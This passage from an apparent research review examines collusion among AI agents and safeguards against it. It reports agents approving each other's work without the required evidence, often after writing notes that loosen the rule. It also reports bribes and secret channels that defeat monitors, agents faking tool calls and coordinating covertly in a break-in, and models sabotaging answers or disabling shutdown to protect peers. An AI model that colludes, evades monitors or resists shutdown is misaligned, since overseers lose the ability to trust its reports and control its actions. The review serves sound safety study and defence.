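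Shi and colleagues tested ten models in an experiment where paired agents checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of what the partner did. Logs usually ran from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but an agent could send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the complete log never arrived and agents should always have rejected the work. In 93.6% of the ten-episode runs, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once.

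The designer's own reward pays for this. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner's verdict matches the true quality of its own. In the runs that Luo and colleagues made with the model Qwen3.6-27B, 87% of the work was correct. Accepting without looking is then right 87% of the time and rejecting is right 13% of the time, so each agent can expect these rewards per episode:

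| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting adds 7.4 to an agent's own reward whatever its partner does, so it is the dominant action. It also adds 7.4 to the partner's reward. The agents don't need side payments, or even an agreement, because the designer already rewards each of them for accepting.

Whether this is collusion depends on the baseline, as with the hospital agents that broke a bad rule. Both agents gain compared with a pair that follows the rule. The designer gets more accurate verdicts on average but loses the assurance that someone has checked the work, which matters when the work is faulty. In Luo and colleagues' runs, the untrained model accepted faulty work in 10.5% of all its verdicts.

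In the first episode the agents follow the rule and reject their partner's work, then usually learn that it was correct. After a few such episodes they write themselves notes that loosen the rule, for example that a good summary should be enough. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote such a note before they first accepted work without a log. When agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had been rejecting work, their next verdict was to accept in 97% of cases after a note that loosened the rule, and in none after a note that left it unchanged.

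More capable models are not reliably better at following the rule. On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and its pairs colluded in 82% of episodes. A competent partner makes the problem worse, because the more often the partner's work is correct, the more an agent loses by rejecting it.

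For the same reason, it isn't enough to add a modest penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting without evidence still pays better whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}.$$

At *p* = 0.87 the penalty λ must be above 11, and at *p* = 0.95 it must be above 36. The designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the agents improved.

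### When the reward stops

If the designer's reward causes the collusion, removing the reward might end it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a shorter version of the game, with two rounds of messages instead of five. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, so that every comparison started from the same point. The experiment used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

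| Change to the saved pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

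Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Once it had started, the agents' memory was enough to keep it going. Deleting only the record of past messages from memory stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding, lowered Gemini's collusion rate to 45% and left DeepSeek's at 100%.

The penalty applied to every acceptance without a complete log. If it falls on the agent that accepts, and 87% of the work is correct as before, it changes the game as follows:

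| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 7.4, 7.4 | 0, 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10, 0 | 2.6, 2.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which rejecting earns each agent 2.6 more whatever its partner does. No-regret learners would drift towards rejecting. The language models mostly kept accepting during the four episodes that Cahyono observed. They may have done so out of habit, since a difference of 2.6 points is hard to notice in four episodes. If each agent could promise to pay the other 2.7 for accepting, accepting would become dominant again, as with the two sellers.

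Adding a message that named the violation worked better than the penalty alone. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15 histories, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes.

Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. The agent that stayed still did so in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. By contrast, according to earlier research that Cahyono cites, Q-learning agents that collude on prices stop when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with.

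If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, with or without an experienced member. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

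A paid arrangement might persist in the same way, just as the no-regret learner kept cooperating after its payments stopped. A language model that remembers being paid for silence might stay silent after the payments end, which would reduce the total payment needed to keep it silent. Cahyono's results make this plausible, but the reward in that experiment came from the designer, not from another agent.

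### A rule that nobody can follow

A badly designed rule may explain these results, since agents that can never see a complete log have little choice but to reject good work or bend the rule. Some of Cahyono's results support this explanation. When the colluding agents learned that they could now send complete logs, they read them and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Their misconduct also didn't spread far. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. The colluding agents had just accepted most of their partners' work without a log, but none of their 60 answers was a lie. In another test, one agent admitted that some of its checks had failed, pointed out that it had accepted its partner's last piece of work, and asked for the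 same in return. The partner accepted the faulty work in 2 of 27 cases.

These tests are the closest in the game to a bribe, but neither offered the agent anything new for breaking the rules. Lying to the auditor would have saved the partner 10 points and earned the agent nothing. To test bribery, an experimenter could let the partner promise the agent some of those 10 points in exchange for the lie, and see how the agent's answers changed with the size of the promise.

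The impossible rule can't fully explain this. Luo and colleagues also ran the game with a message limit high enough for the complete log to fit, and their untrained model still accepted work without the complete log in 35% of its verdicts, counting logs with only formatting changes as complete. Asking for the log and reading it takes effort, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right.

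Cahyono's figures may still overstate how long collusion lasts, because they come only from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The kind of task matters too. In a pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 of 25 episodes after the agents were told that the reward had stopped.

Impossible tasks also played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a package repository as a shared message board to coordinate the attack. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scoring program to mark unsolvable tasks as passed.

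### Agreements not to check

Agents can also trade promises not to expose each other. In Liar's Bar, the bluffing game that Zeng and Rudzicz used, players check each other by challenging claims they doubt. Of the 1,869 secret messages that allied players exchanged, about 74% contained an agreement not to challenge each other. This trade works only because both players have something to hide, so a monitor with nothing to hide would need a different side payment to stay silent.

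Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether models would accept a secret tool. They offered twelve models either a private channel or a secret strategic hint, and described both as unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Someone offering a bribe has no reason to call it unfair, so the refusals in the first test are weak evidence that these models would turn down a bribe.

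An alliance also needs a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a hint, but it usually invited Claude, which always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. This fits Drexler's point that one unwilling agent can stop a scheme, although GPT-4.1 could have formed an alliance with a different partner.

In the second game, Cleanup, four players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Players can also freeze each other for a few steps. Once two players shared a secret tool, the two outsiders cleaned and fought much less, and their scores almost stopped rising. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.79 with the hint and 0.67 with the channel. Only four small models took part in the actual games, so it isn't clear how larger models would use the tools.

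### What messages reveal about actions

A monitor that reads other agents' messages may still misjudge their behavior. Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a cooperative team a secret channel and repeated the experiment with 19 models. A language model scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and the researchers separately measured whether the pair did better relative to the rest of the team.

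| | Pair gained an advantage | Collusion score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Told to maximize the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The results without an instruction are only weak evidence that the channel has an effect. If chance alone decided whether a pair came out ahead, 11 or more of the 19 models would show an advantage about a third of the time. Chance would produce a result as strong as the one with the instruction, 15 or more models, only about 1% of the time.

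Even with the instruction, models with higher collusion scores didn't gain a bigger advantage, and the correlation was slightly negative. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude in their messages but then often choose ordinary actions. A monitor that relied on messages would flag those agents for harm they hadn't done, and could miss a pair that gained an advantage without discussing it.

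Reading the agents' written reasoning may not help much in detecting collusion either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude tacitly even when prompted not to. The experimenters could also steer the agents' reasoning towards collusion or competition in a way that another language model couldn't detect from the text.

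### Sellers under an overseer

Monitoring agents' messages can still change their behaviour if they know about the monitoring. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers could message each other.

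In some sessions, an overseer agent read the messages and rated them for collusion from 1 to 4. A rating of 4 limited all sellers to messages of five characters for the rest of the session. In some sessions the sellers also received a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission them if they didn't keep profit margins healthy. The average prices were:

| | No pressure from the chief executive | Pressure for higher margins |
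|---|---|---|
| No overseer | $90.52 | $96.26 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $96.16 |

The overseer lowered the average price by about $4 when nobody was pressing for profit, but had almost no effect when the chief executive was pressing for it. Sellers kept trying to coordinate within the five-character limit, for example by sending a downward arrow to suggest lower prices.

High prices hurt the buyers who paid them but didn't clearly help the sellers. In sessions with no overseer, total profit averaged $378 under pressure and $451 without pressure, and it varied widely between sessions in both conditions. Sellers who held out for high prices probably made fewer sales. If the sellers didn't gain, the high prices were not even weakly collusive compared with the sessions without pressure.

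The overseer's job was also unusually easy because the sellers had no way to offer it anything. They could only hide their coordination from it or accept the consequences. The experiment therefore shows what an honest overseer can do, and how a threat from an agent's owner can cancel the effect. It did not test whether the overseer would stay honest if the sellers could pay it.

### Protecting another agent for nothing

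Some models protect another agent without receiving anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested models that had learned about their past interactions with another AI system and had no instruction to protect it. All of them, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes tried to protect it by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to comply, or trying to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The highest rates reached 99%. Models did this more for peers that had cooperated with them, but also did it for peers they recognized as uncooperative.

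This seems to conflict with Cahyono's finding that GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor for their partners. But the experiments used different models and different stakes. Cahyono's partners stood to lose 10 points, while the peers in the other experiments faced being shut down. A model that is honest about small violations may still cover up one that would get another system shut down.

Cooperative behaviour towards a monitor could therefore work somewhat like a payment in advance, even if the monitored agent expects nothing in return. Designers calculate the reward that makes a scheme collusion-proof by assuming that the monitor cares only about what it receives. If the monitor acts as though it also minds the other agent's loss, the designer has to offer a larger reward, and may need to offer a reward even when the agents cannot pay each other.

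## Safeguards for systems in which agents can pay each other

An agent can buy a monitor's silence only if it has a way to pay, the monitor prefers the payment to reporting, and the designer doesn't notice. A designer can try to prevent any of these conditions, or change the agents' rewards or training to give them less reason to collude. A non-exhaustive search found only one of these safeguards, a deposit scheme for robots, tested with agents that offered each other payment.

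### Blocking, taxing and capping transfers

A designer who trains the monitor can leave transfers out of its reward, which makes the transfer efficiency *k* zero. If another company owns the monitor, the designer may still be able to tax payments to it. Suppose a report would cost the agent 100, money moves without loss, and favours have an efficiency of 0.2. If the designer takes a share τ of every payment, the agent will use whichever method loses less, so

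$$k = \max\{0.2,\ 1 - \tau\}.$$

A 50% tax lowers the reward needed to keep the monitor honest from 100 to 50, and an 80% tax lowers it to 20. A higher tax, or even a complete ban on money, lowers it no further because the agent switches to favours. The human organizations Tirole describes are already at this limit, since people who make hidden transfers seldom use money.

A cap on payments has the same weakness. If the monitor can receive at most 15 in money, the agent can pay 15 and spend its remaining 85 on favours worth 17. The monitor then needs a reward of 32. The agent can also evade the cap by sending money through several other accounts.

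AI agents may give up even less than people do when they exchange favours. When two agents check each other's work, each can reward the other by approving its work unread, at no loss to itself. A designer who blocks payments should therefore also make sure that the monitored agent never judges the monitor's work.

A tax on all payments would also prevent useful contracts. In the lopsided prisoner's dilemma, the row user paid just over 1/3 for cooperation and kept about 5/3. With an 80% tax, it would have to pay 5/3 for the other user to receive 1/3, leaving it with the same 1/3 it gets without a contract. It is better to tax or block only payments to monitors, including those sent through a third agent.

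The designer can also refuse to enforce contracts between an agent and its monitor. Without enforcement, the agent can credibly promise only δ times its stake, which is 50 if the stake is 100 and δ is 0.5. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests rotating monitors, as agencies rotate their inspectors. If the designer has an 80% chance of replacing the monitor after each round, δ for that relationship falls to 0.1, and the agent can credibly promise only 10. Rotation won't help if the new monitor shares its predecessor's owner or memory, because the deal can continue.

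Closing the message channel can also work. With the channel closed, GPT-6-Luna agents that Cahyono had allowed to start colluding accepted only 4 of 60 pieces of work. But agents also need messages for legitimate cooperation, and they may find other ways to signal, such as the timing or order of their actions.

### What payment systems record

In Tirole's factory example, an owner who could see and control payments between the engineer and the worker got honest reports for a flat wage. Whether a designer can see payments between AI agents depends on the payment system.

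The most widely used payment system built for agents is x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains how it works. An agent requests something, such as data, from a server, and the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A company called a facilitator then checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

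Anyone can look up these payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million of them on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, worth a total of $44.1 million, or an average of about 32 cents each. The record gives the payer's and recipient's addresses but not who controls them. By tracing where the money came from, Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments went from an address to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked addresses, and only 15% went outside any group they could identify.

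Their method was designed to find fake trade, so it would miss a bribe. A bribe to another company's monitor does go to someone else, so it would be among the 15%. Small, regular, automated payments wouldn't look suspicious either, because honest agents buy data that way.

The blockchain doesn't show what a payment was for. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, which the paid server and the facilitator can both read. The facilitator can therefore notice a bribe more easily than the public can, but the two parties can describe the bribe as a purchase of data.

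Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving that a user authorized a purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how signed mandates and receipts form a trail of evidence for each transaction. The trail helps an investigator who already suspects a payment, because the user can't easily deny having approved it, but it doesn't stop a company from approving a bribe. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that auditors need evidence beyond the transaction itself, including the agent's budget, its counterparty and the policy it was following.

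Even a complete record of payments would omit promises that never result in a payment, such as the large promises an agent can use to silence a panel of monitors. Agents would therefore have to register their promises and contracts as well as their transfers.

The designer should hide these records from the agents, because colluders could use them to check that everyone is sticking to the deal. The European Commission faced a similar problem when container shipping companies used public announcements to signal future price increases to each other, and it made them stop publishing such planned increases.

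### Giving outsiders a say

An early veto can protect a single neighbour or buyer, but ten thousand customers would need a representative to use it for them, and the sellers could bribe that representative.

The designer can instead charge the agents for the harm they do. In the earlier example, A gains 5 from a joint action, B loses 2 and C loses 10. A and B together gain 3, so any charge above 3 stops them, whichever of them pays it, because payments between them can't raise their total. The designer could even underestimate C's loss as 4 instead of 10 and still protect C.

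However, the designer has to recognize the harmful action when it happens. If A and B could also take a similar action that benefits C, and the designer couldn't tell the two apart, the charge would stop both.

### Paying the first to confess

The scheme in *Breaking the Secret* requires every agent to put down an honesty deposit *D* when it joins the system. If one of *n* colluders reports the others, it collects their deposits, a total of (*n* − 1)*D*. Only the first valid report earns a reward. The colluders can gain most by taking all *M* of the system's tasks for themselves. If each task brings a profit of *u*, every colluder then earns *Mu*/*n*, so reporting pays at least as well when

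$$(n-1)\,D \ge \frac{Mu}{n}.$$

The required deposit is largest for two colluders, at *Mu*/2. The simulations had 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, so the deposit would have to be 50,000 if the tasks cost nothing to carry out. The largest deposit in the tests was 4,000.

The scheme often worked anyway. With no deposit, language-model agents always colluded. In the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. More random agents stopped only at 3,000 to 4,000. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek colluded in 63% of cases when informers were anonymous and 85% when they weren't. The theorem doesn't explain these results, because the deposits were far below its worst-case requirement. The agents may have expected smaller profits from colluding, or simply responded to the warning.

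In a demonstration with real robots, two robot arms controlled by AI models competed to collect two blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. The left arm offered the car a side payment, a share of its profit, to block the right arm. The car did so, and the left arm collected both blocks. The right arm was not part of the deal, so this is a clear case of AI agents using a payment against a third party. The car also started an auction between the arms for its help. Once the deposit scheme was in place, the models avoided collusion, and some offered to report it. But the paper gives no figures for how often the agents made such offers or how often the scheme prevented them.

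The theorem also leaves out what colluders would pay an informer to stay silent. Suppose a monitor earns 20 for a report that costs an agent 100. The agent can transfer money to the monitor without loss, and software releases the bribe only if nobody reports. The monitor and the agent have each put down a deposit *D*, and whoever reports the deal first collects the other's deposit. If the agent confesses first, it still loses 100 but keeps its own deposit.

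The monitor can get 20 + *D* by reporting, so it won't accept a smaller bribe. If only the monitor can collect a deposit, a report costs the agent 100 + *D*, and the agent will pay up to that amount for silence. If the agent can also collect the monitor's deposit by confessing, a confession costs it only 100 − *D*, so it won't pay more than that.

| Deposit | Least the monitor accepts | Most the agent pays if only the monitor can collect | Most the agent pays if either can collect |
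|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | 150 | 50 |

If only the monitor can collect the deposit, a bribe is possible no matter how large the deposit is, because a larger deposit also gives the agent more to lose from a report. If either the monitor or the agent can collect, reporting is more profitable than any bribe once the deposit is above 40.

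Colluders can still defeat the deposit scheme with a contract that destroys additional deposits of their own if anyone reports. If the official deposit is 50 and each of them puts 11 into such a contract, the monitor will accept a bribe of 59 and the agent will pay up to 61, so the bribe is possible again. The scheme therefore depends on the designer controlling what other contracts the agents can make.

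Rewards for informers also encourage false accusations. In *Breaking the Secret*, an informer must pay a second deposit, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report. An agent that falsely accuses four others gains 4*D* if the manager believes it and loses *D* otherwise, so lying is profitable on average if the manager believes more than one in five false reports. The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused agents then behave as the informer predicted, and reports made after the damage has begun earn nothing. That rule suits plans to block a robot, but it is less suited to exposing a monitor that stays silent, because the monitor is usually hiding something that has already happened.

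### What human leniency programmes take for granted

Competition authorities have long used leniency to break up cartels. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes a version for pricing programs, in which the authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. If the sellers have been paying each other to keep prices high, the guarantee would have to cover those payments too, because a seller that cuts its price loses them.

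Leniency for a cartel member that confesses works because the other members expect punishment, but AI agents are difficult to punish. A developer can copy a sanctioned agent, change it slightly and deploy it as a new one. Investigators may also be unable to trace collusion to a particular agent or training decision, which leaves it unclear whether the developer or the company using the agent should be liable. Some agents may have learned to collude without representing what they do as collusion, so they would have nothing to confess. Others might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

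Deposits solve part of the identity problem, because the owner pays in advance and loses the money even if it deletes the agent. But if one owner secretly controls both the informer and the accused, that owner collects its own deposit. The designer therefore needs to know who owns each agent, which the public record of x402 payments doesn't show.

### Detecting collusion from work and from activations

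A designer who can't see payments can look for their effects. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) models two agents whose pay per unit of work falls as their combined output rises. The agents can gain by producing less in total. If one is more capable, it does all the work and pays the other to do nothing.

The principal in this model averages each agent's output over *n* rounds and compares it with what a competing agent would produce. If both averages are off by more than a set margin, the principal penalizes the agents from then on. Random variation can also cause false alarms. If it moves an agent's output within a range of 1, and the margin is 0.1, the probability of wrongly flagging that agent is at most

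$$2e^{-0.02n},$$

which falls below 1% after about 265 rounds. Aguiar and colleagues prove that the principal can deter collusion this way if the relationship continues forever, while agents that meet a limited number of times can still profit from it. The result is purely theoretical.

The designer can run the test without information about payments, but must know how honest agents would perform. If an honest monitor finds evidence in a quarter of its checks, it will produce 16 empty reports in a row only 1% of the time. But the designer may not know how often an honest monitor would find evidence, because that depends on how often the monitored agent misbehaves. The designer could plant known faults and count how many the monitor reports. The monitored agent could defeat this by telling the monitor which faults are its own, so that the monitor reports only the planted ones.

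Another approach is to detect collusion from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it works. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random colluding case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on a card game with secret signals, where the best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed.

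*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of this kind of success. In its simulated committees, some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse of two options. One flaw is scoring a discussion after the vote. A simple rule that looked only at the votes scored 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote.

The second flaw is that every colluder in the earlier tests had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A published probe couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders, scoring 0.46. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the model's input, so it had mostly detected the instruction rather than the decision to follow it.

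The third flaw is in the comparison with monitors that read only the public discussion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's target before the vote, so such a monitor had little to find.

Some signal remained after these corrections. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to follow it. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Its best version caught 45% of attempts with 1% false alarms. But their main probe scored 0.50 on the agents that had learned to approve each other's work. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 on the same conversations, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

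None of these tests involved payments. A probe that detects instructions might flag a monitor that was offered a bribe and refused it, even though a designer would want to keep that monitor. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a customer using a closed model doesn't have.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

In the game where two agents approve each other's work, the scoring system itself rewards collusion. Luo and colleagues left that scoring unchanged and trained the agents to resist it. Their method, PROVE, uses a separate training reward that depends on whether the complete log arrived:

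| | Agent accepts | Agent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | 1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 no matter how often the partner's work is correct. So the designer doesn't have to raise a penalty as the agents become more capable.

PROVE trains each step separately. It compares a verdict with the same verdict in other runs of the same tasks, so a correct rejection is rewarded even in a run where the agents later colluded. A private note gets the same reward as the verdict that follows it. PROVE also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because training them only on reviewing made them worse at solving tasks. After four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7% of their tasks with this reward and 80.8% without it.

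The full training took 192 interactions of six episodes each. In ten-episode tests on new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. A trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

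The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong. After such feedback, they wrote a note that loosened the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for untrained agents. They then accepted without the log after 9% of those notes, compared with 72% for untrained agents.

The improvement was smaller when messages were long enough to carry the complete log. If logs with only formatting changes count as complete, trained agents still accepted without a complete log in 21% of their verdicts, down from 35%. The method also needs an evidence check that the agents can't tamper with. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not change.

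Nobody has tested whether an agent trained this way would resist a bribe. If the agent kept learning from the same reward, and payments counted towards it, a promised payment of more than 1 would again make accepting without the log more rewarding. If its weights were fixed, the promise couldn't retrain it, but the agent might still change its verdict after reading the offer.
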